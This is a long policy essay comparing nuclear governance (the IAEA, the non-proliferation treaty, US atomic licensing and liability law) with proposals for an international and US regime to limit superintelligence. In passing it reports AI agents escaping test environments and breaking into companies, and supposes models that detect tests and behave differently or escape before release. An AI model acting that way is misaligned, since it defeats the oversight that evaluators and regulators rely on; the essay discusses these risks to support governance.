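He recommends steps that fall well short of a halt. Governments would register existing chips, require that new ones transmit their location, and encourage small customers to rent computing from large data centres instead of buying chips. They would keep chip-making equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspection, pay for research on monitoring, and require developers to report what their models can do. The United States and China would also tell each other where their main data centres are.

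Most of these steps are easier than agreeing on a treaty, and they would be useful even if governments never agreed on a limit. The controls on chip-making equipment are the exception, because they could make China less willing to negotiate the treaty they are meant to make possible. The other steps would not stop a fixed limit from giving less protection over time. When Scher and colleagues published their draft in November 2025, they believed it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. At a sixfold yearly gain, the same protection in November 2026 would have required a limit of about 1.7 × 10^23 operations instead of 10^24.

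## Could an AI agency copy the IAEA and the non-proliferation treaty?

A limit on superintelligence would need an organisation to run the inspections. Most proposals take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as the model, because its inspectors have checked nuclear plants around the world for more than half a century. But the proposals copy different parts of the agency's work, so an "IAEA for AI" can mean quite different things. The IAEA publishes safety standards, inspects nuclear material, helps poorer countries use nuclear technology, and reports suspected cheats to the UN Security Council, which can punish them.

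### Atoms for Peace

In December 1953, seven years after the Baruch Plan failed, President Eisenhower proposed that governments give uranium from their stockpiles to an international agency, which would distribute it for farming, medicine and electricity. The IAEA opened in Vienna in 1957, but it never held the large stock of uranium he had described. Governments preferred to trade reactors and fuel directly. At first the agency inspected only the plants and material that a supplier or owner asked it to watch.

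Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme encouraged trade in civilian nuclear technology, which also spread the means of making bombs. In the 1950s Canada helped India build a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both in return for a promise of peaceful use. India extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel and used it in May 1974 to set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Atomic Assistance* that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes.

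### The bargain of 1968

By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and in 1968 they opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) for signature. The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China), and bars them from passing their weapons on. Every other member gives up nuclear weapons and lets the IAEA inspect all its nuclear material. In return it gets access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise, with no deadline, that the nuclear-weapon states will negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Any member can leave with three months' notice.

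France and China did not join the non-proliferation treaty until 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, wrote in the magazine Asterisk in 2023 that the early treaty was like a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier".

India's nuclear test in 1974 led exporters to tighten controls on nuclear sales. That year, a group of them published a "trigger list" of nuclear goods that they would sell only if the buyer accepted IAEA inspection. The main exporters, including the Soviet Union, also began meeting privately in London and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines are voluntary, but members have written them into their own laws.

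### How inspectors account for plutonium

IAEA safeguards resemble the audit of a warehouse. For each plant and period, inspectors compare the opening stock *B*, the receipts *R*, the shipments *S* and the closing stock *E*. The amount missing is

*M* = *B* + *R* − *S* − *E*.

If nobody has taken anything, *M* should be zero, but measurements are never exact. A plant that extracts 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, with an overall error of 1 per cent, could lose 80 kilograms without an obvious discrepancy, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's own figure. Inspectors therefore take stock more often at such plants, seal containers and install cameras. The agency aims to discover a diversion of separated plutonium within about a month, because a prepared state could turn it into a bomb in weeks.

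The method works because matter is conserved, so a thief who removes plutonium leaves less behind.

### Why only nine?

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. A month earlier Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, had given him a secret study that named eight countries that might acquire them within a decade: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Half of them eventually built a bomb, though only China and Israel had done so by 1973. The study predicted that many more countries would follow as costs fell, but only nine have nuclear weapons today. South Africa built six and then dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their soil.

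Almost nobody predicted this. Robichaud cites a survey of forecasts from 1949 to 1964, the overwhelming majority of which treated the spread of the bomb as inevitable. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country able to build a bomb had yet resisted the temptation. But Canada, which had worked on the wartime project, had already chosen not to build one. Such restraint is evidence against the claim that states can never resist a powerful technology.

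Cost explains little of why countries have refrained from building nuclear weapons. Pakistan and North Korea built them despite being poor, while Germany, Japan and Sweden never did, though they could easily have afforded to.

Alliances better explain why some countries did not build nuclear weapons. The United States protected its allies in Europe and Asia on the understanding that they would not build their own, and the Soviet Union kept its allies from trying. South Korea and Taiwan each worked towards a bomb in the 1970s, when American protection looked less certain, and stopped under American pressure. But Sweden also gave up its plans, and it had no formal ally.

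The treaty's effect is hard to isolate, because governments that had already decided against the bomb were the most likely to sign. Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in a 2016 statistical study and still found that members were less likely to pursue weapons. The most likely reason is that inspections of its neighbours' nuclear plants make a government less worried that they are building a bomb, so it has less need of its own.

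Robichaud thinks the non-proliferation treaty succeeded mainly because the great majority of governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages of the bomb and decided they did not want it. In his view, treaties, security guarantees and sanctions shifted the balance. If he is right, an AI treaty would lack the main cause of that success. A bomb has no everyday use for a government, whereas nearly every government wants more capable AI. A country could want capable AI without wanting superintelligence, but the same chips and many of the same methods lead to both.

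An AI agency would also have to meet a higher standard than the nuclear regime, because stopping 95 per cent of countries from building superintelligence could still be a complete failure. About 95 per cent of countries have no nuclear weapons, and the world has survived the exceptions partly because each new nuclear state faced others that could retaliate.

### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Iraq was a member of the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha in the 1980s. They checked the material Iraq had declared and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at other sites. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, governments accepted that the IAEA had to look for undeclared work as well as count declared material.

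In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol. Under it, a government describes its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to the manufacture of centrifuges. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to test for traces of uranium. This testing has proved very effective. In 2003 it let inspectors find particles of enriched uranium at a workshop in Tehran that Iran had extensively renovated before letting them in. But the protocol is voluntary, and by Robichaud's count it was in force in about 140 countries in 2023.

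Inspections in North Korea uncovered evidence of a false declaration, but enforcement failed to keep the country from getting a bomb. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. Chemists analysed samples and concluded that it had done so several times. North Korea then announced that it would leave the NPT, suspended its departure during talks with the United States, and accepted a freeze on its reactors in 1994. The deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and left the treaty in January 2003. The Security Council did not penalise it for leaving, and North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006.

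An AI treaty that let members leave on three months' notice, as the non-proliferation treaty does, would give even less protection, because a government with a very large data centre could finish a major training run long before the notice period ended.

Iran has stayed in the NPT, but its relations with the inspectors have broken down. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations for the first time in almost twenty years. Israel attacked the next day, and Iranian officials accused the agency of preparing the way for the attack. In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany restored the UN sanctions that a 2015 agreement had lifted, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. When the board demanded that November that Iran account for its enriched uranium, Iran cancelled an inspection arrangement made two months earlier.

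These cases suggest that, after a few alarming failures, inspectors can learn to find what they once missed if they are given money and legal powers. The Security Council has improved much less, because its permanent members protect friendly governments.

### From OpenAI to the United Nations

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". The authority they proposed would cover any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. It would inspect systems, require audits, test them against safety standards and restrict their deployment. The IAEA also sets standards and carries out inspections, but it has no comparable power to restrict use, since it cannot license a reactor or order one to shut down. The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other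 public figures, called for an international AI safety body the same month. Mary Robinson, then the group's chair, repeated the call the next year in *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the idea of an AI agency modelled on the IAEA in June 2023. In September 2024 his advisory body more cautiously recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and left an agency with powers of verification and enforcement for later, if the risks grew. The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 to discuss a technology that was "evolving faster than the rules meant to contain it", in the words of Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). Neither body carries out inspections, and the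 panel is closer to the UN's climate science panel than to the IAEA.

Others wanted firmer rules, and in September 2025 a group of scientists and politicians asked governments to agree on binding "red lines" by the end of 2026. The Hans India's *World Leaders and AI Pioneers Urge UN to Establish Binding Global AI* lists possible bans, including bans on AI systems that copy themselves and on AI in nuclear command. Mary Robinson, the former Irish president, supported the call, as did Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the organisation that polices the ban on chemical weapons. In March 2026 another open letter, Club of Rome's *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session*, called for a special session of the UN General Assembly on artificial general intelligence.

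The pressure grew after AI agents broke out of their test environments that summer. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called self-regulation by companies "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’: Türk* (2026). Ivonne A-Baki, a candidate to succeed Guterres, told the news agency AFP that governments should regulate AI like nuclear weapons and that the United States and China had to agree on its future (Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026)). The next day, Robinson and Üzümcü argued in their TIME essay *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that governments had already managed global risks such as nuclear weapons and infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI. Their earlier red lines copy the standard-setting function by defining what nobody may build or do. Robinson also called for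 a safety body, which would uphold such rules.

World leaders discussed AI at the General Assembly the following week. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. They warned of systems escaping human control or falling into the wrong hands (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026).

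Guterres was more specific at a summit in Barbados in November, where he urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). Participants also proposed a form of benefit-sharing, in which shared regional pools of AI chips would give every country a basic level of computing power (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day Guterres told the Security Council that nuclear energy, like aviation and medicine, had earned trust because governments held its makers to account (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

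A week later, Altman and Brockman said they wanted AI laboratories to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. In 2023 they had looked to an international authority to set such conditions.

Two academic proposals from 2024 build on the bargain in the non-proliferation treaty rather than on the IAEA. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe modelled "Chips for Peace" on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. As Hatz summarises it, participating states would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits widely and together withhold essential inputs, above all chips, from states that stayed out. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), who also revived the idea of an international monopoly, describe an "NPT+" that would allow a limited spread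 of advanced AI, with rules on its use and a share of the benefits for others.

| Proposal | Functions copied | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's founders, May 2023 | Standards, inspection | An authority tests and audits the largest projects and can restrict deployment |
| Chips for Peace, 2024 | Standards, benefit-sharing, enforcement | Members regulate their developers and deny chips to outsiders |
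| NPT+, 2024 | Standards, benefit-sharing | A few states hold advanced AI under rules on its use |
| Red lines, 2025 | Standards | Governments ban the most dangerous uses and behaviour |
| Guterres, November 2026 | Standards, inspection | Common baselines and tests, with independent oversight |
| Barbados participants, November 2026 | Benefit-sharing | Regions share pools of chips |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Standards | Laboratories agree on limits and on safeguards before each step |

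### No agreed danger and nothing to weigh

Robichaud doubts that the IAEA model fits AI. IAEA inspectors know what a safe reactor looks like, which activities could lead to a bomb and how to monitor them. In 2023 experts did not agree on the equivalents for AI. The agency's main task is to stop peaceful nuclear technology from being used to make weapons, whereas many AI researchers worry just as much about a civilian system that escapes control.

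The events of 2026 partly address the first point. Governments have now seen AI agents break into real companies, and the declaration by 22 countries shows that some accept loss of control as a danger. But inspectors need something they can measure, and "AI must stay under human control" is only an aim. Common tests could provide a measurement if the laboratories and governments agreed on them, which is a good reason to begin with standards.

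The objection about material is harder to answer. Chips are in one way easier to account for than plutonium, because inspectors can count them one by one with no measurement error. They could apply the IAEA's formula to a data centre and expect to find exactly zero chips missing. The formula fails for model weights because someone can steal a model by copying it. The original stays in place, so the closing stock is correct and *M* is still zero. An AI agency could therefore keep accurate records of chips without detecting that someone had copied a model trained on them.

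Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because verification is "practically impossible". He pointed to secret development, the number of users, the technology's rapid spread and the ease of embedding it in other systems. These are strong reasons not to inspect everything that uses AI, but they apply less to an agency that watches only the few sites able to train the most capable models. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that states can limit how companies develop and release such models in ways that independent auditors can check. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that states' willingness to accept an agreement can depend on how well they can verify it.

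### Slow institutions and weak enforcement

The IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol forty years after its founding. Robichaud finds this encouraging, because weak rules can be strengthened after warnings such as India's nuclear test and Iraq's secret programme. That argument depends on having decades to strengthen the rules and on surviving the warnings. The computing needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year, so rules that took even five years to revise would be badly out of date.

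A treaty can adapt faster if its text leaves out technical details such as numerical limits. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that the NPT did not specify how inspections would work, and each state settled the details with the IAEA. An AI treaty could likewise set the purpose and the duty to accept inspection, and let a technical body lower the limits every few months. Governments would then have to trust that body with decisions worth billions of dollars, and the largest governments would probably demand a veto.

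Private ownership does not by itself prevent inspection. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects privately owned chemical plants, and the IAEA inspects privately owned reactors. In both cases, governments agree to the inspections and make their companies comply. Eoin McNamara (2024) argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* that the expert networks designing AI safeguards are closer to commercial interests than the nuclear scientists who worked on government programmes were, so their advice may be less independent.

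Enforcement is the most serious of these problems. The IAEA can only report a violation to the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. An AI agency under the same arrangement could not obtain sanctions against either of these countries, the two most likely to build a superintelligence. A-Baki acknowledged that the Council is paralysed but would not promise a change in its permanent membership.

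Some designs avoid the Council. Hatz describes hybrids that combine functions from the IAEA, the climate science panel, the physics laboratory CERN and the International Civil Aviation Organization. The aviation body offers the most useful lesson on enforcement. It audits how well each government supervises its airlines, and the United States refuses new flights by airlines from countries whose supervision it judges too weak. Airlines press their governments to comply because they want the routes. Aguirre similarly wants every country to bar AI companies from its market if they fail basic safety requirements. This could put pressure on a company with customers all over the world, but it would not stop a secret military laboratory that sells nothing.

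The two leading rivals could also inspect each other. Argentina and Brazil both ran secret enrichment programmes under military rule. After civilian governments took over, their presidents visited each other's plants, and in 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency that sends inspectors from each country to the other's sites. They also let the IAEA inspect, and both later joined the NPT. The case shows that rivals can start with mutual visits and build up to inspections without waiting for the rest of the world. But neither country had a bomb or thought the other was about to gain permanent dominance.

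### A club within the club

India has always refused to join the NPT because the treaty lets only five countries keep nuclear weapons. Many members share the complaint. The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked in 1986, eighteen years after the treaty's promise to negotiate disarmament, and the review conferences of 2015 and 2022 both ended without an agreed final document. In 2017, 122 governments voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons completely, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

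Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that an AI regime run by a group of advanced states could harden global inequality in the same way. There is also a practical problem, because a treaty that let only the United States and China continue would exempt the countries closest to superintelligence. A similar exemption was workable in the NPT because the treaty dealt with the danger of many new nuclear states and left the superpowers' rivalry to deterrence and arms control. With superintelligence, the rivalry between the leading countries is probably a greater danger than the spread of the technology to more countries.

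O'Keefe's plan partly addresses this by requiring the leading states that join to reduce the risks of their own frontier AI before they ask others to hold back. It doesn't settle China's position. If China joined, the plan would need a way to check on it, and if China stayed out, the chip embargo would continue the race.

### What would abstaining states get?

Countries with little chance of building superintelligence first have the most reason to accept such a bargain. Suppose a government values sole possession of superintelligence at 1,000. If its chance of building it first is one in 1,000, the right to try is worth 1, and cheap access to foreign AI could easily be worth more. If its chance is 40 per cent, the right is worth 400. Benefit-sharing can therefore win over most of the world at little cost but is unlikely to persuade the United States or China. They would need a different reason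 to stop, such as fear of losing control or confidence that the other had stopped too.

AI has an advantage over reactors as a reward for joining a treaty. A developer can sell access to a model without handing over its weights, so a hospital in Kenya could use a model that nobody in Kenya can copy or retrain. When Canada gave India a reactor, India also got the plutonium it produced. But an AI supplier can cut off the service overnight, and governments dislike depending on a rival for something their hospitals and banks use every day.

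Nuclear diplomats faced a similar worry about reactor fuel. Some countries argued that they needed their own enrichment plants because foreign suppliers might stop deliveries for political reasons. In 2019 the IAEA began storing low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan as a reserve for members whose supply was cut off. An AI version might keep approved models running in several countries, under rules that no single government could change. The regional pools of chips proposed in Barbados could do this, but inspectors would have to watch them, because even a modest pool could train a model that exceeded the strictest limit now under discussion.

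States that renounced advanced AI would also want a promise of defence against neighbours that had not. Alliances did more to persuade countries to give up the bomb than offers of civilian reactors did. But such a promise may be hard to believe if the guarantor's own arsenal might become obsolete. A country that will never win the race is safest if nobody does, so the most valuable thing the leading states could offer is to stop as well, with the deadline and inspectors that the NPT's promise of disarmament lacked.

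### Are chip controls like supplier controls?

In October 2022 the United States barred the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The Netherlands and Japan soon restricted equipment exports too. As with nuclear goods, a few exporters control something that buyers cannot easily make themselves.

Chip controls have a different purpose from nuclear export controls, however. Nuclear suppliers make inspections a condition of sale, so a country that opens its plants can buy a reactor. The chip controls exist to keep China behind, so it cannot get the best American chips by admitting inspectors to its data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union also both helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whereas the United States uses the chip controls against the other leading AI power. China has good reason to evade the controls and build its own chip industry,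 and none to help enforce them.

The Biden administration came closer to the nuclear model in January 2025, when it announced a rule that would have let most countries buy a limited number of chips and let companies buy more if they met security standards. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply with it.

Controls on nuclear technology and on AI chips have both been evaded. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and later sold them to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Even 10,000 chips are enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about ten months.

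Suppliers also make exceptions for important customers. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the rule that buyers must accept inspection of all their nuclear plants, largely because the United States wanted India as a partner. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Neither exception required the buyer to give inspectors more access to its most sensitive work.

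The United States could make its chip controls more like a trigger list by offering chips to any country, including China, that put them in monitored data centres. China would gain computing power, and the United States would learn what China was doing with some of its best chips. American officials would object that this would arm a rival, and that China could expel the inspectors and keep the chips. The risk of China keeping the chips is smaller than the same risk was with reactors, which run for decades, because chips fall well behind the newest ones within a few years. But a race to superintelligence may be over sooner than that.

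## Does state control of nuclear technology fit AI built by companies?

An international agency can inspect only what its members control at home. The United States has controlled nuclear technology since the Second World War, first through a state monopoly and later by licensing companies under an independent regulator. Companies built the leading AI models themselves and sold them around the world. The American government did not begin to influence when they could release those models until 2026.

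| Nuclear step | What changed | AI proposal that copies it |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942 | The army owned the plants and the bombs | A government-led project to build AGI |
| Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | A civilian commission took over, and secrecy became automatic | Security rules for model weights |
| Atomic Energy Act, 1954 | Companies could build and run reactors under licence | Licences for advanced models, with proof of safety first |
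| Price-Anderson Act, 1957 | Operators had to insure their reactors, and the law capped their liability | Liability and compulsory insurance for developers |
| Energy Reorganization Act, 1974 | Congress separated regulation from promotion | A regulator with no duty to promote AI |

### The monopoly and its contractors

Companies did much of the Manhattan Project's work. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a one-dollar fee, but the government owned the plants and the plutonium.

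In November 2024 a congressional advisory commission proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The government could hire AI companies as it hired DuPont, but they would have far more to lose than DuPont did. DuPont had no nuclear business before the war and didn't want one afterwards, whereas OpenAI would be handing over its main product. The Constitution would require the government to pay fairly for any property it took. An openly national project would also look like a bid for sole possession of superintelligence, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to sabotage.

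After the war, U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) set out a programme of "Government control of the production, ownership, and use of fissionable material". It gave the work to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a body of five civilians, and excluded private business. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which now regulates reactors, calls the result "a virtual Government monopoly".

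Congress also kept the wartime secrecy. According to *Security Classification of Information*, the law created a category called Restricted Data for protected atomic information. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if no official has classified it. In 1979 the government used this rule to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, which the writer had pieced together from public sources and interviews. Six months later a newspaper published similar information, and the government dropped the case.

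A secrecy rule for AI could be narrower than the 1946 law. A company can lock up a model's weights and still sell its answers, so strict security would restrict OpenAI's or Anthropic's business much less than that law restricted anyone who wanted to build a power station. Security is also a weak point. War on the Rocks (2025) repeated a description of the leading laboratories as "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) want Washington to treat the laboratories' security as its own responsibility rather than a business decision for the companies.

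The rule would be much harder on developers who publish their weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, and would include speech protections in any licensing system in case they do.

### Licences and proof of safety

In 1954 Congress ended the government's monopoly on technical data and made a private nuclear industry, in the NRC's words, "an urgent national goal". A company needed a permit to build a reactor and a licence to run it. The government owned the fuel until 1964 and leased it to operators, so it could withhold fuel from anyone it distrusted. It has no similar control over AI companies, which own or rent their chips.

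Nuclear operators have to show that a plant is safe before they start it. Wasil and colleagues proposed the same rule for AI in 2024 under the name "affirmative safety". As Hatz summarises it, developers would have to show that certain risks stay below thresholds set in advance. Usually, a regulator has to find the danger instead.

Nuclear engineers can estimate such risks because they know how often pumps and valves fail. The NRC's benchmark is a less than one in 10,000 chance per year of serious damage to a reactor's core. AI developers have no comparable theory of how their systems fail, so they must rely on testing. To be 95 per cent confident that an AI agent escapes its test environment in fewer than one task in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 realistic tests with no escapes. If the company's agents then carried out a million tasks a day, that rate would still allow 100 escapes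 a day. The tests would be even weaker evidence if the model detected them and behaved differently.

Affirmative safety, which requires a company to show that its system is safe, is still the right rule for a system that might be impossible to recall. Without it, a company could go ahead merely because nobody can prove the danger. For a superintelligence, though, nobody yet knows how to demonstrate safety adequately, so an honest regulator would have to refuse the licence. Some supporters of the rule may want that result, but they should admit that the rule amounts to a ban until the science improves.

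### Who pays for an accident?

In 1957 private insurers would cover a reactor for only $60 million, while a government study estimated that the worst accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage. Under the Price-Anderson Act, operators bought all the private insurance they could get and the government promised another $500 million. The law capped total liability at the combined $560 million, about 8 per cent of the worst-case property damage. Reactor owners have since taken over most of the government's share. After a serious accident, every owner in the country would have to contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion, so each has a reason to care how the others run their plants.

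Cristian Trout proposed a similar system for AI in 2024. Hatz writes that the nuclear laws Trout draws on often channel liability to the operator, limit it, and require insurance or a government guarantee. Compulsory insurance addresses a weakness in ordinary liability. A company worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay for only a tenth of it, so it has too little reason to prevent the rest. An insurer might also demand safety measures before agreeing to cover a model.

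But insurers have no history of AI catastrophes from which to set premiums, and nobody would be left to file a claim after human extinction. The operator is also harder to identify than in nuclear power, where a utility runs its own reactor, because thousands of strangers may run an AI model once its developer has published the weights.

### Splitting the promoter from the regulator

The AEC had to both encourage nuclear power and regulate its safety. NRC's *Our History* describes the AEC's regulatory aim as protecting the public without "excessive requirements that would inhibit the growth of the industry". By the early 1970s, some of the AEC's experts were publicly questioning whether emergency cooling systems would work. Critics argued that an agency that promoted reactors could not judge such doubts fairly. On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed the law that abolished the AEC, and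 the NRC took over its safety work in January 1975.

In 1974, Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. AI policy is heading towards the same conflict of interest. The three main AI bills before Congress would all place a new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American business. A separate agency would be safer because it wouldn't also have to promote the industry it regulates.

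### Private laboratories in a rivalry between states

Rehman's Modern War Institute essay adds three dangers that arise because companies lead in AI:

- **Targets.** Important chips, code and people are outside secure government sites. A rival might hack a company or poison its data in peacetime, or even kill a leading scientist, and start a crisis by doing so.
- **Independent actors.** A company might refuse to share a vital technology with its own government, or attack a foreign competitor's computers and draw both countries into a conflict.
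- **Obstacles to arms control.** Cold War negotiators knew in detail what their own side had. A government that doesn't know what its companies have built cannot declare it to a rival.

The break-ins of 2026 support the last point. *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (August 2026) reports that OpenAI's teams saw warning signs for weeks before anyone outside the company found out. State ownership would not guarantee better information, since General Groves misled officials about Soviet uranium from inside a state project. A legal duty to report would solve most of the problem without a change of ownership.

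Rehman suggests that Washington publicly declare some laboratories off limits to attack, or extend its nuclear umbrella over core computing sites during a war. The first idea would be easy to carry out and would reduce misunderstandings. The second faces the credibility problem Schelling described, because few rivals would believe that a president would risk American cities over a company's data centre.

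### Kahl and Mitre's bargain

Governments have seized private property in emergencies. Abraham Lincoln took over the telegraph network during the Civil War, and Rehman thinks a president could use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make AI companies support a war effort. For peacetime, he favours a bargain proposed by Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre. Companies would give the government faster access to their most advanced models and more insight into them. In return, they could get intelligence on foreign adversaries, favourable access to cloud computing, or federal land with the power supply that large data centres need.

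Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, complain that American national security agencies lack early access to the latest models. They want officials to evaluate those models for military value and possible misuse, and to help laboratories obtain energy, computing power and protection from spies. Buchanan and Collins (2025), in *The AI Grand Bargain*, also propose a deal between the US government and the AI industry.

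The AEC made a similar offer in 1955, when it waived fuel charges and did free research for companies that would build reactors. The offer helped create an industry, but it also gave the regulator a stake in that industry's success. An AI bargain would carry the same risk, because officials who had supplied a company's land and electricity, and whose intelligence agencies depended on its models, would find it awkward to shut the company down. The bargain could work for security and early access, where both sides want roughly the same thing, but it is a poor way to decide whether a model is too dangerous to build.

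### How Washington began to approve models

The executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), looked like a mild version of this bargain. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the order covered. Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly did not authorise any compulsory licence.

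Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made a cyber weapon possible, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had exposed only a few minor software vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

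The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Rozenshtein thinks the department probably relied on a rule that treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But a customer who uses Claude over the internet never receives its weights, and export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of software. The Harvard Law Review also considered the law a strained fit. The order might have kept foreign researchers at Anthropic from working on the flaw. The AEC never faced this difficulty, because it chose its own staff and sold nothing to the foreign public.

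The models returned on 1 July. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it received permission for a wide launch in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together created a licensing system, though no single one did. Other companies had seen what happened to Anthropic and could hardly treat a request as optional.

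*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), an October article in the online legal journal *Lawfare*, reports that the government had still not published its framework for reviewing models, so outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

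This kind of secrecy invites abuse. Conner's August article describes a hypothetical president who secretly gives one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election, or holds back a competitor of a company he has invested in. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers at least know when the government is reviewing them.

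The James Madison Institute opposes all licensing because any choke point will eventually become "a tool of political power". It prefers the voluntary tests that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already runs. The danger is real, but since June 2026 it has been a reason to pass a statute, because the president already has the choke point and only a law can attach published standards, deadlines and a right of appeal to it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the existing system "the worst version" of licensing, because it is arbitrary and acts after a model is already in use.

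### Three bills in Congress

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups asked the Senate to let the government, rather than companies, set binding safety standards. By early December there were three serious proposals, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
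|---|---|---|---|
| **Release** | The government can block a dangerous model | Developers need approval first | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block them |
| **Who tests** | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| **Main difference** | No binding federal safety standards | A full licensing system | Developer liability, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

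The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to nuclear practice. A nuclear operator needs permission before it builds a reactor and again before it loads the fuel, whereas most AI proposals apply only when a company is about to release a model. That is too late for superintelligence, which could escape or help build its successor before release. The Act would require models to be tested before a company uses them internally. It would also let CAISI require meaningful human oversight of research, and Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI development.

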